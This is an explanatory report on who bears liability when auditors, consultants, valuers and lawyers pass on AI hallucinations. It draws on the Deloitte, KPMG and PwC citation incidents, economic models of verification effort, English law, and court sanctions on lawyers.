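# Who answers for AI errors that professionals pass on to people who rely on them

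## How an AI error reaches someone who never saw the AI

Auditors, property valuers, lawyers, consultants and doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that other people act on. AI systems sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, such as an invented sale price or a reference to a book that doesn't exist. If the professional misses the error and passes it on, the person who loses money may never have hired the professional or known that AI was involved. Who should bear that loss is partly a matter of fairness to that person, but it also affects how carefully professionals check, since a firm that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to look for them.

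There are four main views. Some people hold that whoever signs the work should answer for it, whatever tools they used. Others think professionals should owe little to anyone outside the contract, leaving outsiders to protect themselves. A third group wants AI companies to bear part of the loss. A fourth would make professionals pay up to a cap, even when they were not careless.

An *intermediary* is a professional or firm that uses AI output in its own work and passes the result on under its own name. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on that work, whether or not they are the intermediary's client. Some intermediaries are also *gatekeepers*, whose approval others need before a deal or project can go ahead. Auditors and rating agencies are the usual examples. The *developer* is the company that builds the AI model or the tool made from it.

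### One valuation, four parties

Suppose a borrower needs a mortgage to buy a house for $440,000. The lender requires a valuation, and the borrower pays for it. The valuer asks an AI tool to find recent sales of similar houses and draft the report. The tool returns three sales, at $390,000, $410,000 and $520,000. The first two prices are right, but the third house sold for $400,000. The valuer takes the average of the three reported prices, $440,000, and signs the report, when the correct average was $400,000.

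The lender lends 80% of the value, so it advances $352,000 when it should have advanced $320,000. Two years later the borrower stops paying and the lender sells the house for $330,000. Leaving interest and costs aside, it loses $22,000 that it would not have lost with a correct valuation.

The developer could have made this error less likely. It can test the tool on thousands of queries to learn how often prices come out wrong, and it can redesign the tool so that every price comes with a link to the land registry. But it cannot know that this particular price is wrong, usually has no idea who will read the valuation, and often cannot see the query. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) released, the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte said that its in-house AI platform, MyAssist, runs on OpenAI's models inside a private cloud that Deloitte manages, and that Deloitte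 keeps prompts and responses confidential. In that case Deloitte is itself the tool's developer, and OpenAI supplies only the underlying models.

The valuer is the only person in the chain who has the draft, knows that an AI wrote it, and can look up the sale. The check might take ten minutes, but whether it is worth the valuer's time is a separate question.

The borrower gets a finished report under the valuer's name. They might notice the wrong number of bedrooms but probably not the wrong price for a house three streets away, and if they want the loan, they have little reason to question a high valuation. Borrowers can still ask whether the valuer uses AI and hold back part of the fee until they are satisfied.

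The lender sees a number and a signature. It could order a second valuation or compare the figure with its own data on local prices. Either step repeats work the borrower has already paid for, and the lender asked for a valuer to avoid doing that work itself.

### Client, known outsider, public

The same mistake can hurt people with quite different relationships to the valuer. The borrower, who is the valuer's client, relies on the report by taking $440,000 as a fair price, and overpays by $40,000. The borrower's contract with the valuer provides remedies for bad work.

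A lender that relies on a valuer's figure when it advances money is a *known outsider*. The valuer knows who the lender is and what it will do with the figure, but the lender has not paid the valuer and has no contract with them. To recover its losses, the lender generally has to persuade a court that the valuer owed it a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person.

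The *public* relies on the valuation if the lender pools the mortgage with thousands of others and sells bonds backed by the pool. A pension fund that buys the bonds sees a loan at 80% of the value of the house, when the true ratio is 88%. The valuer could not have known that this fund would rely on the valuation, or how many others would. Company audits also have a wide readership. In *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026), Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University, says that an audit firm's stamp on a company's accounts gives him more confidence in them, and that governments regulate auditing because of this public interest.

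### The consultancy reports of 2025 and 2026

Many of the documented AI errors in professional work come from consulting, where firms publish their reports and strangers can look up the footnotes. (Court filings, in which lawyers have cited cases that do not exist, are another large source.)

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000), according to a government procurement notice found by CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote and cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist. It also gave an article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular software design, although the article was about the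 conditions governments attach to welfare. The report also attributed invented words to a federal judge.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted the problem when he saw Crawford credited with a book far outside her field. He had never heard of the book and decided that it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted the press.

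Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI output but corrected only some of the errors. The firm told the Department of Finance in a letter that staff had used MyAssist and ChatGPT at the end of the project for what it called publishing tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. The staff had training in the limits of these tools.

The client had little chance of catching the false references. It had agreed to the use of AI to analyse software code. Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that the client learned of the false references from a journalist's enquiry, and that Deloitte's staff apologised without telling it that AI was the cause. Deloitte had meanwhile assured the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause, and the client demanded a written correction.

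The department also demanded repayment of the final instalment of the fee, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price. In Deloitte's (2025) apology in October, the chief executive accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Both Deloitte and the department stood by the report's findings. The department published a corrected report that month and had to correct the text again in February 2026, according to a notice on the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

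The department did not have to prove any loss to get this money, because the last payment depended on a report of professional quality and the report fell short. Welfare recipients, who had the most at stake in the review, had no payment to withhold. *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release, reports that the system suspended payments nearly 350,000 times in the first quarter of 2025. There is no evidence that the false footnotes caused any of those suspensions. Deloitte's review was critical of the system and could not assure the government that it complied with the law.

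The government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan, which it published in May 2025. According to CTV News, the plan was meant to guide ten years of hiring. Justin Brake, a local reporter, found at least four citations to papers that do not exist or do not appear to, and described them that November in The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*. At least two of them supported advice that a health authority could act on. Deloitte cited one for the claim that financial incentives to recruit and keep staff save money in the longer run, and another for the claim that hiring locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Martha MacLeod, whom Deloitte named as a co-author of the first paper, said that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and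 never had the financial data for one.

In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, that corrections would not change the findings, and that it was "fully responsible" for the quality of its work. It did not answer a question about a refund. The province also stands by the plan because, it says, the plan's long-term value lies in a forecasting model that the citations did not affect.

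A resident then complained to the provincial accounting regulator. Brake reports that the regulator decided to investigate but concluded in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction, because a consulting company, Deloitte Inc., had signed the contract and only the accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, is on its register. Stack commented that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation without the same scrutiny. A reader who trusts a report because it carries Deloitte's name may therefore be relying on supervision that does not cover it.

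The cases that came to light in 2026 involved papers that the firms published to promote their own expertise, with no paying client. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the errors. Its investigations end by inviting readers to try the product, so it has an interest in finding many errors. It also publishes its workings, so readers can check some of its counts.

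A KPMG paper from October 2025 described how companies around the world use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only five of the paper's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the faulty citations garbled the title of a source that does exist. Whether the sources support KPMG's claims is a better test. GPTZero matched 33 citations to a likely source, and its table lists 12 of these as supporting the claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway for the railway's use of AI agents, but the release does not mention AI.

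KPMG withdrew the paper, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026). AI probably caused the errors, but this is inferred from their pattern, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. EY, another Big Four accounting firm, had already withdrawn a Canadian paper on cybersecurity after GPTZero judged more than 70% of the paper's 27 citations to be invented, broken or wrong, according to National Technology's *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*.

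PwC, the last of the four, followed in July. A second investigation under the same title, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, examined four papers from PwC Middle East. In one, the firm promoted a method called Citizen Pulse and wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. GPTZero found no evidence for this in the cited sources, though PwC Australia did run surveys under that name between 2018 and 2023. Another paper put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million. The International Energy Agency's figure for 2024 was 3.58 million, so an investor in charging stations who relied on the paper could lose money.

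Only four citations in the PwC papers met GPTZero's strict definition of an AI fabrication. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times verified the errors independently. One web address in a footnote still carried a tag showing the link came from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, PwC told the newspaper that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

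Trade publications repeated KPMG's claims, and GPTZero shows popular chatbots presenting material from both firms' papers as fact. An intermediary who asks a chatbot for background may therefore receive another intermediary's uncorrected error without the footnote that would have revealed it.

These incidents led to embarrassment, corrections, withdrawals and one partial refund. No published account identifies an outsider who lost money by relying on the false material, or involves a known outsider in the lender's position. This is probably partly because Rudge, Brake and GPTZero found the errors in public documents, where anyone can search for a title. A valuation goes to a borrower and a lender, and a wrong price in it looks no different from a correct one.

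### Errors in private documents

The best-known evidence on private work is a September 2026 survey of finance professionals, reported in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026). In it, 62% of respondents said they believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and the other 38% were confident that none had. Randall writes that 46% of the first group chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", though the percentages would also fit 46% of all respondents.

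Macabacus, which sells software for preparing and checking financial models and deal documents, sponsored the survey and drew on its own base of 75,000 users. Its press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), does not give the number who answered. The headline mentions only clients, but the 62% also includes errors that reached internal decision-makers, so some may never have left the firm. Respondents reported what they believed, and nobody audited the documents. The 62% is therefore weak evidence about how often errors reach clients, though it is some evidence that the people who produce this work don't trust their own checks to catch mistakes.

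In the same survey, 85% said they spend 30 minutes or more checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. Only 23% of firms had what Macabacus counts as comprehensive safeguards, which combine approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and structured review. Among analysts and associates, who often produce the drafts, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents and directors whose job is to review the drafts.

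## When checking pays the professional, and when it pays everyone

Half an hour spent checking an AI draft costs a firm money, and the firm doesn't keep all of the benefit. If a valuer catches a wrong price in time, the lender avoids a bad loan, but the valuer saves only what it would have had to pay for the mistake. The gap between those two benefits explains much of why *checking effort*, the time and money an intermediary spends looking for errors in AI output before passing it on, can be too low.

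Counting everyone's gains and losses, a check is worth making if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss > cost of the check

Here the error rate is the chance that the AI's output contains a mistake that would cause the loss. The intermediary has to multiply by one more number, its *recovery chance*. This is the probability that someone discovers an error that caused a loss, traces it to the intermediary and gets paid for it. The check pays the intermediary only if

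error rate × share of errors caught × loss × recovery chance > cost of the check

The legal economist Shavell (1983) set out the general form of this problem in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm. Someone who might cause an accident makes the same calculation, but counts harm only up to the value of their assets and multiplies it by the chance of a lawsuit. Shavell proves that they take the care that would be right for society if the harm were only that discounted amount. If there is a 20% chance that a loss will be recovered from a valuer, the valuer treats a £50,000 loss as if it were £10,000.

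American courts use a version of the first condition to test for carelessness. The test comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. In Casebriefs' summary, liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of injury multiplied by the injury's size. A valuer can therefore be careless by this test and still save money by skipping the check.

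### A £100 check

In this example with invented figures, a valuer uses an AI tool to find comparable sales. A wrong price that goes undetected costs the lender £50,000, and the lender has a 20% chance of recovering that loss. A check costs £100 and catches 70% of errors.

If the tool makes such an error in 4% of valuations, the check prevents an average loss of £1,400 per valuation (0.04 × 0.7 × £50,000). The valuer's share is £280, which is more than £100, so the valuer checks. The errors the check misses leave an expected loss of £600.

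Now the developer improves the tool and the error rate falls to 1.4%. The check would prevent £490 of loss but save the valuer only £98, so the valuer stops checking. Every error now reaches the lender, and the expected loss rises to £700, which leaves the lender worse off even though the tool has improved.

| Error rate | Loss the check would prevent | What the valuer would save | Does the valuer check? | Expected loss that remains |
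|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £1,400 | £280 | Yes | £600 |
| 2% | £700 | £140 | Yes | £300 |
| 1.4% | £490 | £98 | No | £700 |
| 0.5% | £175 | £35 | No | £250 |
| 0.2% | £70 | £14 | No | £100 |

When the tool's error rate falls from 4% to 1.4%, the valuer gains £80 per valuation and the lender loses £80. At 4%, the valuer pays £100 for the check and an average of £120 in compensation. At 1.4%, it stops checking and pays an average of £140 in compensation. If it had kept checking the better tool, the two together would have lost £310 per valuation, including the cost of the check, instead of £700.

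The valuer stops checking when the tool's error rate falls to about 1.43%. Below about 0.29%, the check prevents less than £100 of loss, so no one should pay for it. Lenders have a problem only between those two rates, and a tool that improves enough will drop below that range. With these figures, an unchecked tool with an error rate below 1.2% is safer than the original tool with checks.

The valuer's sum assumes that checking doesn't change the valuer's chance of paying for an error that gets through. But under negligence law, a valuer that can prove it took reasonable care owes nothing for the errors it missed. Checking then saves the valuer its entire expected liability, which is £140 at a 1.4% error rate, and it keeps checking until the rate reaches 1%. When the valuer stops, the lender's expected loss still rises, from £165 at a 1.1% error rate to £450 at 0.9%. But under this rule the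 lender is no worse off than it was with the 4% tool.

The valuer may also worry about its *reputational capital*, the future business it would lose if people learned that it had approved bad work. At a 1.4% error rate, it would keep checking if it expected to lose at least about £1,000 of business for each error it had to pay for. At 0.5%, the expected loss would have to be about £93,000.

But the benefits to society may be larger than the lender's savings. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models firms whose verification also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use. Each firm pays the full cost of its verification but gets only a small part of the benefit, so they all verify too little whenever liability is imperfect. A valuer who reports a wrong price to the developer helps other valuers in this way. The paper assumes these shared benefits and doesn't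 measure them, so it is hard to say how much they would add to the £490.

Courts could in principle close the gap by raising damages. Shavell (2008), in the survey *liability for accidents*, explains that if injurers pay only some of the time, damages should rise in proportion. If the chance of recovery is one in five, the valuer would owe five times the loss, or £250,000. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies extra damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The valuer has such a chance, but a small valuation firm may not have £250,000. Liability insurance would help it pay, but would also weaken its reason to check if the insurer can't see how carefully it does so.

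### Why better AI makes checking harder to pay for

The rarer errors are, the more a valuer must expect to pay for each one that gets through before checking saves it money. For a £100 check that catches 70% of errors, that amount is about £10,200 when the error rate is 1.4% and about £28,600 when it is 0.5%. It reaches £50,000, the full loss, at an error rate of 0.29%. Below that rate the check costs more than the losses it prevents, so a valuer who always paid for the full loss would make every check that was worth making.

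The reviewer is usually an employee, who never pays anything close to the full loss. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: as AI becomes more reliable, employers have to pay more to keep reviewers attentive, and a rational employer might prefer a less reliable tool or accept occasional failures.

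Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An employer can't see how hard a reviewer works and pays according to whether the final answers are correct. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy and the reviewer is neutral about risk, the expected payment needed to keep effort above a given level grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Other schemes based on accuracy, including random spot checks, may cost less, but their cost still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant known errors among the tasks, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails on its own.

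### The model of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi

The valuer in the example always uses AI and decides only whether to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let a worker make both decisions. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and *s*, the effort spent verifying what comes back. Both run from 0 to 1. If the worker finds an error, they do the task again themselves. The probability that the final answer is right is

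(1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *w*

where *w* is the worker's own chance of getting the task right, *a* is the AI's, and φ(*s*) is the chance of spotting an AI error with effort *s*. The three terms cover tasks that the worker does by hand, tasks that the AI gets right, and AI errors that the worker spots and then corrects. In the example that Huang and colleagues use for their graphs, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Handing over everything unchecked therefore lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. With verification, delegation raises the success rate only if the worker spots more than 38% of the AI's errors.

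The worker also weighs effort against the benefit of being right and the penalty for being wrong. Verifying the AI's output takes less effort than doing the task by hand, but redoing the task after finding an error takes just as much.

With verification effort held fixed, every extra bit of delegation brings the worker the same gain or loss, so the worker's best choice of *d* is either 0 or 1. In the same example, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Unchecked delegation lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units but saves the effort of doing the task by hand. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will therefore do everything by hand if that takes 1.35 units of effort, but will hand everything to the AI and check none of it if it takes 1.45.

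If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, delegating without checking loses the worker only 0.7 units. A worker who is poor at spotting errors and needs 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand therefore switches to the AI, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues find this pattern among workers who are quick at the task but bad at checking, while workers who check well generally gain from having AI.

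The sudden change in the basic model is mainly in how much work people delegate. Workers who already use AI gradually reduce their checking to nothing as it becomes less worthwhile. They can stop all at once if the first few minutes of checking find almost nothing, or if starting a check is costly. The valuer's £100 check is like this because a valuer either looks up a sale in the land registry or doesn't. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply as workers delegate more, some workers hand over only part of their work and the transition is smoother, but those who verify badly can still do worse than without AI.

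This can happen without *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own checking would have shown it to be wrong. The worker in the model knows exactly how often the AI fails and skips the check because it isn't worth the effort to them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model, in which people follow AI advice even when they know their own judgment would be more accurate, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort. If this is right, warning professionals about AI errors won't be enough when they already know the error rate. But when Huang and colleagues let the worker overestimate the AI, more workers delegate in a way that leaves the institution worse off than it was without AI.

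Evidence that real people behave like this has to come from experiments on human effort. Huang and colleagues offer only an illustration, using one clinician and 38 cases from a dataset of radiology diagnoses. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. From this they estimate that the clinician spotted about 9% of the AI's errors, but one more correct answer with the AI would have doubled the estimate. They also excluded cases where the clinician overrode a correct AI answer, because the model doesn't allow for them.

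### What the model leaves out

The model has two parties, a worker and the institution that employs them, and no relying party. The institution loses something when the worker fails, and Huang and colleagues judge the worker's quality by the institution's gains and losses. If the institution is a valuation firm that pays for one error in five, the calculation includes only a fifth of the lender's loss. By that measure, moving from the checked 4% tool to the unchecked 1.4% tool counts as an improvement worth £80, and the lender's matching loss is left out.

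A professional firm can therefore have two gaps, one between the lender's loss and what the firm pays, and another between what the firm pays and what its employee stands to lose. Closing one gap does not close the other. If a court makes the firm pay in full, the firm has a reason to want careful checks, but it still has to get its junior staff to make them.

The model also covers a single task, and the worker's skill at verification never changes. People in practice have to learn how reliable a tool is. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), each user can do the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it. Users learn the AI's true reliability only when they verify, and accepting answers unchecked gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression. A valuer who sensibly stopped checking when the error rate was 0.2% might not notice if an update raised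 it back to 4%.

### What each view would change

People who want professionals to answer for the work they sign would raise the recovery chance. In the £100 example, raising it from 20% to 50% lowers the error rate below which the valuer stops checking from 1.43% to 0.57%.

People who think professionals should owe little to outsiders would accept that the lender's claim has almost no chance of recovering its loss, and would expect the lender to protect itself. This could work well if the lender could make the same check for £100, because it bears the loss and would check whenever doing so was worthwhile. If the check cost the lender £300, it would check only at error rates above about 0.86%.

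Making developers share the liability is mainly a way to lower the error rate. The size of the improvement matters, because a fall from 1.4% to 0.5% cuts the expected loss on unchecked work from £700 to £250, but a fall from 4% to 1.4% made the lender worse off. Developers can also make checks cheaper. If a link to the land registry cut the cost of a check to £40, the valuer would keep checking until the error rate fell to 0.57%, the same threshold as with a 50% chance of recovery. Better links might also help the valuer catch a larger share of errors, reducing the loss that remains after checking. How to divide the liability between the developer and the professional is a separate problem.

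Making the valuer pay without proof of carelessness, up to a cap, would raise the lender's chance of recovering money but lower the amount it could recover. If that chance rose to 60% and the cap were £20,000, the valuer would expect to pay £12,000 for each error that got through, compared with £10,000 now. With a £15,000 cap, it would expect to pay £9,000 and would have less reason to check than it does now.

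## The view that whoever signs the work should answer for it

Supporters of this view see no need for special rules about AI. If a careless assistant had found the false sale price in the valuation example, the valuer who signed the report would have had to answer for it, and supporters think the same should apply when a machine found it. The valuer picked the tool and could have looked up the sale in ten minutes. The borrower paid for a valuer's judgment, which costs more than a list of prices from software. The lender had never heard of the tool and trusted the person who signed the report.

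A further, practical argument is that a signature gives the person who lost money one name to pursue, which makes recovery more likely. A lender might well give up if it first had to find out whether the mistake began with the valuer, the tool's maker or the company that trained the underlying model. The signer is also better placed to claim the money back from the tool's supplier, because it has a contract with the supplier and the lender does not. A hospital that pays a patient harmed by an AI tool could try to recover the money from the developer, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It could use an indemnity in the purchase contract, or a 1978 statute that lets one liable party claim a contribution from another.

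The view has a mild form, in which signers pay only when they were careless, and a strict form, in which they pay for every error in work they sign. The law on professionals mostly follows the mild form, so a lender who relies on a valuation bears the loss when a careful valuer misses an error.

### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The best-known theory of why the law penalises people for failing to stop a wrong comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when liability should fall on people who might have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor were its main beneficiaries. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants and lawyers who answer for their clients' frauds are the standard case.

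Suppose a company plans to raise money using false accounts. It stands to gain millions, and it may be insolvent by the time anyone sues, so the threat of a fine may not stop it. Its auditor earns only a fee and can block the deal by refusing to sign the accounts. A fairly small penalty on the auditor may therefore prevent a fraud that a large penalty on the company would not.

This approach works only if penalties on the wrongdoer and the gatekeeper's private reasons for refusing are too weak to prevent the wrong. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost, and be able and willing to block it even if the client objects or threatens to go elsewhere. Gilson (1990) applied the approach to lawyers whose clients sue for tactical reasons, and asked whether lawyers could detect such suits and would want to block them, and whether clients would let them.

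An AI error that involves no deceit fits the first condition badly, because there is usually nobody to deter. No court can fine the software, and the developer did not set out to deceive anyone. A borrower who gives the valuer's tool false details of an extension would be an ordinary wrongdoer, but in most cases the valuer has simply written a report with a mistake in it, and negligence law already applies to that without any theory of gatekeepers. The part of Kraakman's reasoning that still applies is that a refusal to sign stops the harm, whether the falsehood came from a fraudster or from software.

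The second condition holds whenever the recovery chance is low, as it was for the valuer who skipped the £100 check.

Honest errors make the third condition easier to meet. A client who wants a fraud approved will press the auditor or find another one, but no client wants invented citations. Clients may still refuse to pay for the hours spent checking for them, and they probably object less to errors that suit them, such as an inflated valuation.

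The effort needed to detect an error varies most. A valuer can look up a sale price in a register, and anyone can search for the title of a book. To find out whether an AI tool has summarised a court case correctly, someone has to read the case. A radiologist has no register that lists which shadows on a scan are tumours. Kraakman's reasoning therefore gives most support to liability for errors that the signer could easily have found by checking an authoritative source.

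### What English law expects of professionals who use AI

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology, published a legal statement on unintended harm from AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, found that existing law can deal with most disputes over such harm. The statement is guidance that courts don't have to follow. But the Taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and the Taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

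The Taskforce treats AI as a tool that professionals use. AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable, and an employer cannot be liable for AI's errors in the way it would be for an employee's. Professionals must use AI with the same reasonable care and skill as any other tool. A court would decide what that requires using expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies. For doctors, Clyde & Co expects the *Bolam* test to remain central: a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

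A profession therefore has some influence over its own standard. If most competent valuers stopped looking up sales because their tools had become reliable, a valuer who did the same would have a better defence, though a judge could still find the practice illogical. Professions have less influence under the American cost-benefit test from *Carroll Towing*.

The Taskforce's examples of carelessness start well before anyone reads the output. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists the ones for lawyers:

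- using a system on client work without investigating it first, or without enough testing to know that it suits the task
- not understanding it well enough to explain to the client how it helps
- using AI to assess a claim's chances without telling the client
- putting confidential material into an insecure system
- failing to review an output before the client gets it, or to look for errors and biases in the system

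Telling the client about the AI does not excuse poor work. The Taskforce also considers a barrister who uses AI to write submissions and leaves in authorities that the AI invented. According to *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026), that barrister has breached the duty of care and may be in contempt of court.

Some duties stay with an organisation whoever does the work. NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, owe their patients such a duty. If a trust buys an AI diagnostic tool, it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Here English law comes closer to the strict form of the view. A lender who relies on a valuer has no such protection. Supporters of the view and those who think professionals should owe little to strangers disagree mainly over whether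 the valuer owes the lender any duty at all.

Professionals can also be negligent for *not* using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the Taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours; an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among too many similar transactions for people to review one by one; and a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider AI for searching a large volume of documents.

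This view is weakest when a careful professional relies on a faulty tool. If a clinician reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong, Clyde & Co expects the defence to argue that there was no breach of duty and that the claim therefore fails. The patient would then have to consider a claim against the developer or supplier, which has its own difficulties.

Poor records, however, can help the claimant. English courts sometimes read a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove. The Taskforce suggests they might do so when a professional should have recorded why an AI output seemed reliable but did not. This would raise the claimant's chance of recovery in cases where nobody can reconstruct what the valuer checked. It also gives firms a reason to follow the advice Vos has repeatedly given lawyers and judges, to check the output and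 keep an audit trail showing they did.

### What courts do to lawyers who do not check

Court filings give the best evidence of how this works in practice, because judges have punished hundreds of lawyers for AI errors in them. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, as they would with a trainee's work. The claimant's barrister and legal representatives each had to pay £2,000 towards the other side's costs, and the court referred lawyers to their regulators but started no contempt proceedings, according to the International Bar Association's *UK judge warns lawyers about risks of AI use in court*.

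The errors in the First-tier Tribunal's *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) were harder to spot. Gary Elden was appealing against about £211,000 of tax, mostly on the sale of a flat. He left the appeal to the chartered accountants Strauss Phillips & Co, who repeatedly missed deadlines, and the tax authority, HMRC, asked the tribunal to strike it out. The accountants replied with a written argument that cited five cases. All five exist, but the accountants' summaries of three were wrong or misleading. They described one of these, *Hok*, as a failed attempt by HMRC to have an appeal struck out, when it was about penalties for late payroll returns.

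Judge Allatt found this out by reading the decisions. At first the firm would neither confirm nor deny using AI, and said that the question did not matter. After seeing a draft of the ruling, it admitted using AI for "conciseness and consistency" but maintained that the summaries were accurate. Then it blamed an editor who had put the wrong case names above the right text. The judge did not find this explanation fully coherent, because the case that was supposedly intended had nothing to do with HMRC. She held that the person who relies on AI is responsible for its accuracy, and that the failure to check was professional incompetence by any regulated person involved.

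The accountants had submitted the argument in Elden's name, although he told the tribunal that he had contributed nothing to it, and he was the one who might have lost the appeal. The judge said that the conduct of the case up to the hearing would have fully justified striking it out, and HMRC had cited an earlier ruling that an adviser's incompetence does not improve the client's chances. She let the appeal continue, partly because Elden came in person and promised to do better. She also ordered that his next written argument include the full judgments, quote from them directly, and come with a signed statement from each contributor. Anyone who helps him must state which facts and summaries they personally checked. The order ties each helper's signature to what they checked, which a name at the foot of a document does not always do. Tax Journal has since listed a costs case between the firm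 and HMRC under the heading "Costs, unverified AI summaries and unreasonable conduct".

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to US legal data. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587.

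Penalties for the American lawyers are usually modest. About a fifth of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. Just over a quarter record a sum of money, counting the other side's legal fees as well as fines, and the median sum is $3,000. The largest is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court said that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. Candour can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

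Whether a $3,000 penalty is enough to make checking worthwhile depends on what checking costs. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, worth $600, to check the citations in a brief, one unchecked brief in ten contains an invented case, and opponents or judges notice half of these. A $3,000 penalty then costs the careless lawyer an average of $150 per brief. Checking saves money only if getting caught costs more than $12,000 in total. A suspension could cost that much, and so could losing clients who read a public order. Many lawyers in the database probably lost more from damage to their reputation than from the fine.

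Publicity has not stopped the problem. The software developer Simon Willison expected the first widely reported case, in 2023, to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, as he recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). Charlotin's list of such cases had 116 entries in May 2025 and 1,352 by April 2026. For American lawyers alone, Vaquill counted 14 cases in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The professional bodies for English lawyers issued guidance after the 2025 High Court ruling, but a firm still relied on an insolvency rule that does not exist, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*.

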